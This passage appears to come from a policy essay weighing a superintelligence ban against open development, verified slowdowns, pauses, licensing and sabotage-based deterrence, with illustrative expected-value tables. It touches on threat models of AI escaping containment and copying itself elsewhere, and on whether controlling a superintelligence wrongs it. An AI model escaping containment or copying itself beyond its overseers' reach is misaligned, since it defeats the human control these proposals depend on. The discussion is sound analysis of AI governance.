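People who break a ban may also take less care than the companies that obey it. Suppose that catastrophe costs 100, success gains 1, and not building is worth 0. Under open development, somebody certainly builds a superintelligence, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a ban, only lawbreakers build one, with a 20 per cent risk:

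| Policy | Chance that somebody builds it | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | 100% | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 | −4.05 |
| A ban that is often broken | 30% | 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100) | −5.76 |
| A ban that is seldom broken | 10% | 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100) | −1.92 |

With these figures, building superintelligence is a bad bet in every case, but the often-broken ban is worse than open development. The ban is better only if the chance of a breach is below about 21 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous superintelligence is but disagree about a ban because they expect different amounts of cheating.

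The figures are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If the ban did harm worth 3, for example by delaying medical research, even the seldom-broken ban would score −4.92, below open development. But open development might involve several attempts. If five companies each ran an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the single attempt in the table. The sums also leave out what people might learn during a ban. If ten years of research cut the risk to half a per cent, building would be worth 0.995 − 0.5, or about +0.5, and there would no longer be a reason for the ban.

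Supporters of a ban think breaches can be kept rare. Miotti points to the few companies that can make advanced chips and to data centres that satellites can see, although some sites could stay hidden. Countries in the agreement could respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence work. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some states might be reckless enough to go ahead, and calls for strict enforcement.

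Miotti and Browne both make the political argument for such an agreement, which is that no government wants anyone, including itself, to build something that could overthrow it. This argument persuades only governments that accept the first two premises, because a government that expects to keep control of its own superintelligence has a strong reason to want one. Aguirre reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week.

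The draft treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Without this restriction, more efficient training methods would keep reducing the compute needed, until a ban had to cover ordinary consumer computers. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the relevant work, so inspectors could interview many of them. But scientists can have ideas without a data centre, and a government with the power to question them about their ideas could easily abuse it.

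### Slower development, licences and sabotage

A ban is justified only if it is better than the other ways of reducing the danger. One alternative is to approach superintelligence more slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States, China and other major powers. Companies in several countries would make their systems more capable gradually and be open about everything except the weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Researchers could then study stronger systems, as LeCun wants, without racing to build them. The plan would need much the same international agreement as a ban, and it would fail if one of the gradual steps went too far.

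Bostrom would place the pause later, and sums up the idea as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build AGI, then stop for a while before releasing it widely. During the pause, researchers could study the real system in a restricted environment and perhaps use it for safety research. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months, and fairly fast progress for about another year. This plan assumes that people can contain the system safely while they study it. Anyone who accepts the first premise will doubt that, because a system that could escape after release might also escape before it.

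The plan to use AI systems to solve alignment during a short pause has a similar difficulty. The draft treaty objects that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. The plan could still work if some systems are both strong enough to help and weak enough to control. The drafters think it might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

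A pause can also have bad effects that depend on who orders it. If the leading company gives up part of its lead to test more carefully, the pause ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. Bostrom thinks current leads last only a few months, so such a pause may also be very short. A government can order a longer pause, but if it exempts national security, the work may move to the military, with less openness. Progress in chips and methods could continue during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban could last forever because each new group of decision-makers finds a reason to wait a little longer. The Statement's conditions offer some protection against that, but only if someone is required to check whether developers have met them.

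Licensing allows a company to continue development if it can show that its work is safe. Aguirre would combine licensing with liability for companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous work, especially AI that improves itself. Castro prefers monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. Both approaches deal well with harms that people survive and can learn from. They do much less about a catastrophe after which no courts remain, so safety from superintelligence depends almost entirely on checks made before anyone builds it. Bostrom considers a safety standard better than a ban in theory, but thinks its criteria could be hard to write precisely enough.

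Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another by threats. A state that rushes to build a superintelligence would endanger every country if it lost control of the system, and might be able to dominate its rivals if it kept control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, by secretly damaging a training run or, at the extreme, attacking the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in it.

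Deterrence is appealing because it doesn't depend on a treaty or on trust, but it requires states to decide how much progress by a rival is too much. That is hard because AI systems improve gradually, without a signal as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting that threshold and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no clean technical solution. They recommend warning rivals clearly about how a dispute would escalate, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent. Even so, a state could misread a rival's project and start a war over a system that was never dangerous, or strike too late, after the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

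Deterrence and a ban overlap, because the draft treaty also allows its members to disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions fail. The treaty's advantage is that governments would agree beforehand on what is forbidden, and inspectors could settle some suspicions before anyone acted on them.

### Who would hold the controls?

A ban can also appeal to people who think control would work. The draft treaty warns that an aligned superintelligence might give whoever built it unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and that perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state could use superintelligence to build a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) quotes the complaint that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

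This argument replaces the first two premises with the claim that a controlled superintelligence would give its controllers too much power. A breakthrough in control would then increase the danger, because the people in charge would have a more dependable tool. The Statement's first condition would also be insufficient by itself, since scientists could agree that a system was controllable even if a dictator controlled it. Governments would need to decide who may give the system orders, and who can overrule them, before lifting a ban.

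Enforcing a ban would concentrate power too. Officials would track chips, inspect data centres and question researchers, and Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong. The treaty's drafters accept this danger but think the present course is far more dangerous. They suggest sharing authority between countries, defining it narrowly and making its use visible. An inspector who can close a data centre has much less power than the owner of a superintelligence. But inspectors would have their powers from the first day of the ban, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would ever be built.

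Nyholm's objection to controlling others, as in slavery, could also apply to controlling a superintelligence. If a superintelligence had interests, making it reliably obedient might wrong it, even though obedience would make it safe for people. Giving it more freedom would reduce the wrong but increase the danger, and not building it would avoid both. This reason not to build it would remain even if the control problem were completely solved. The reason applies only if a superintelligence can be wronged, and high intelligence alone doesn't establish that.
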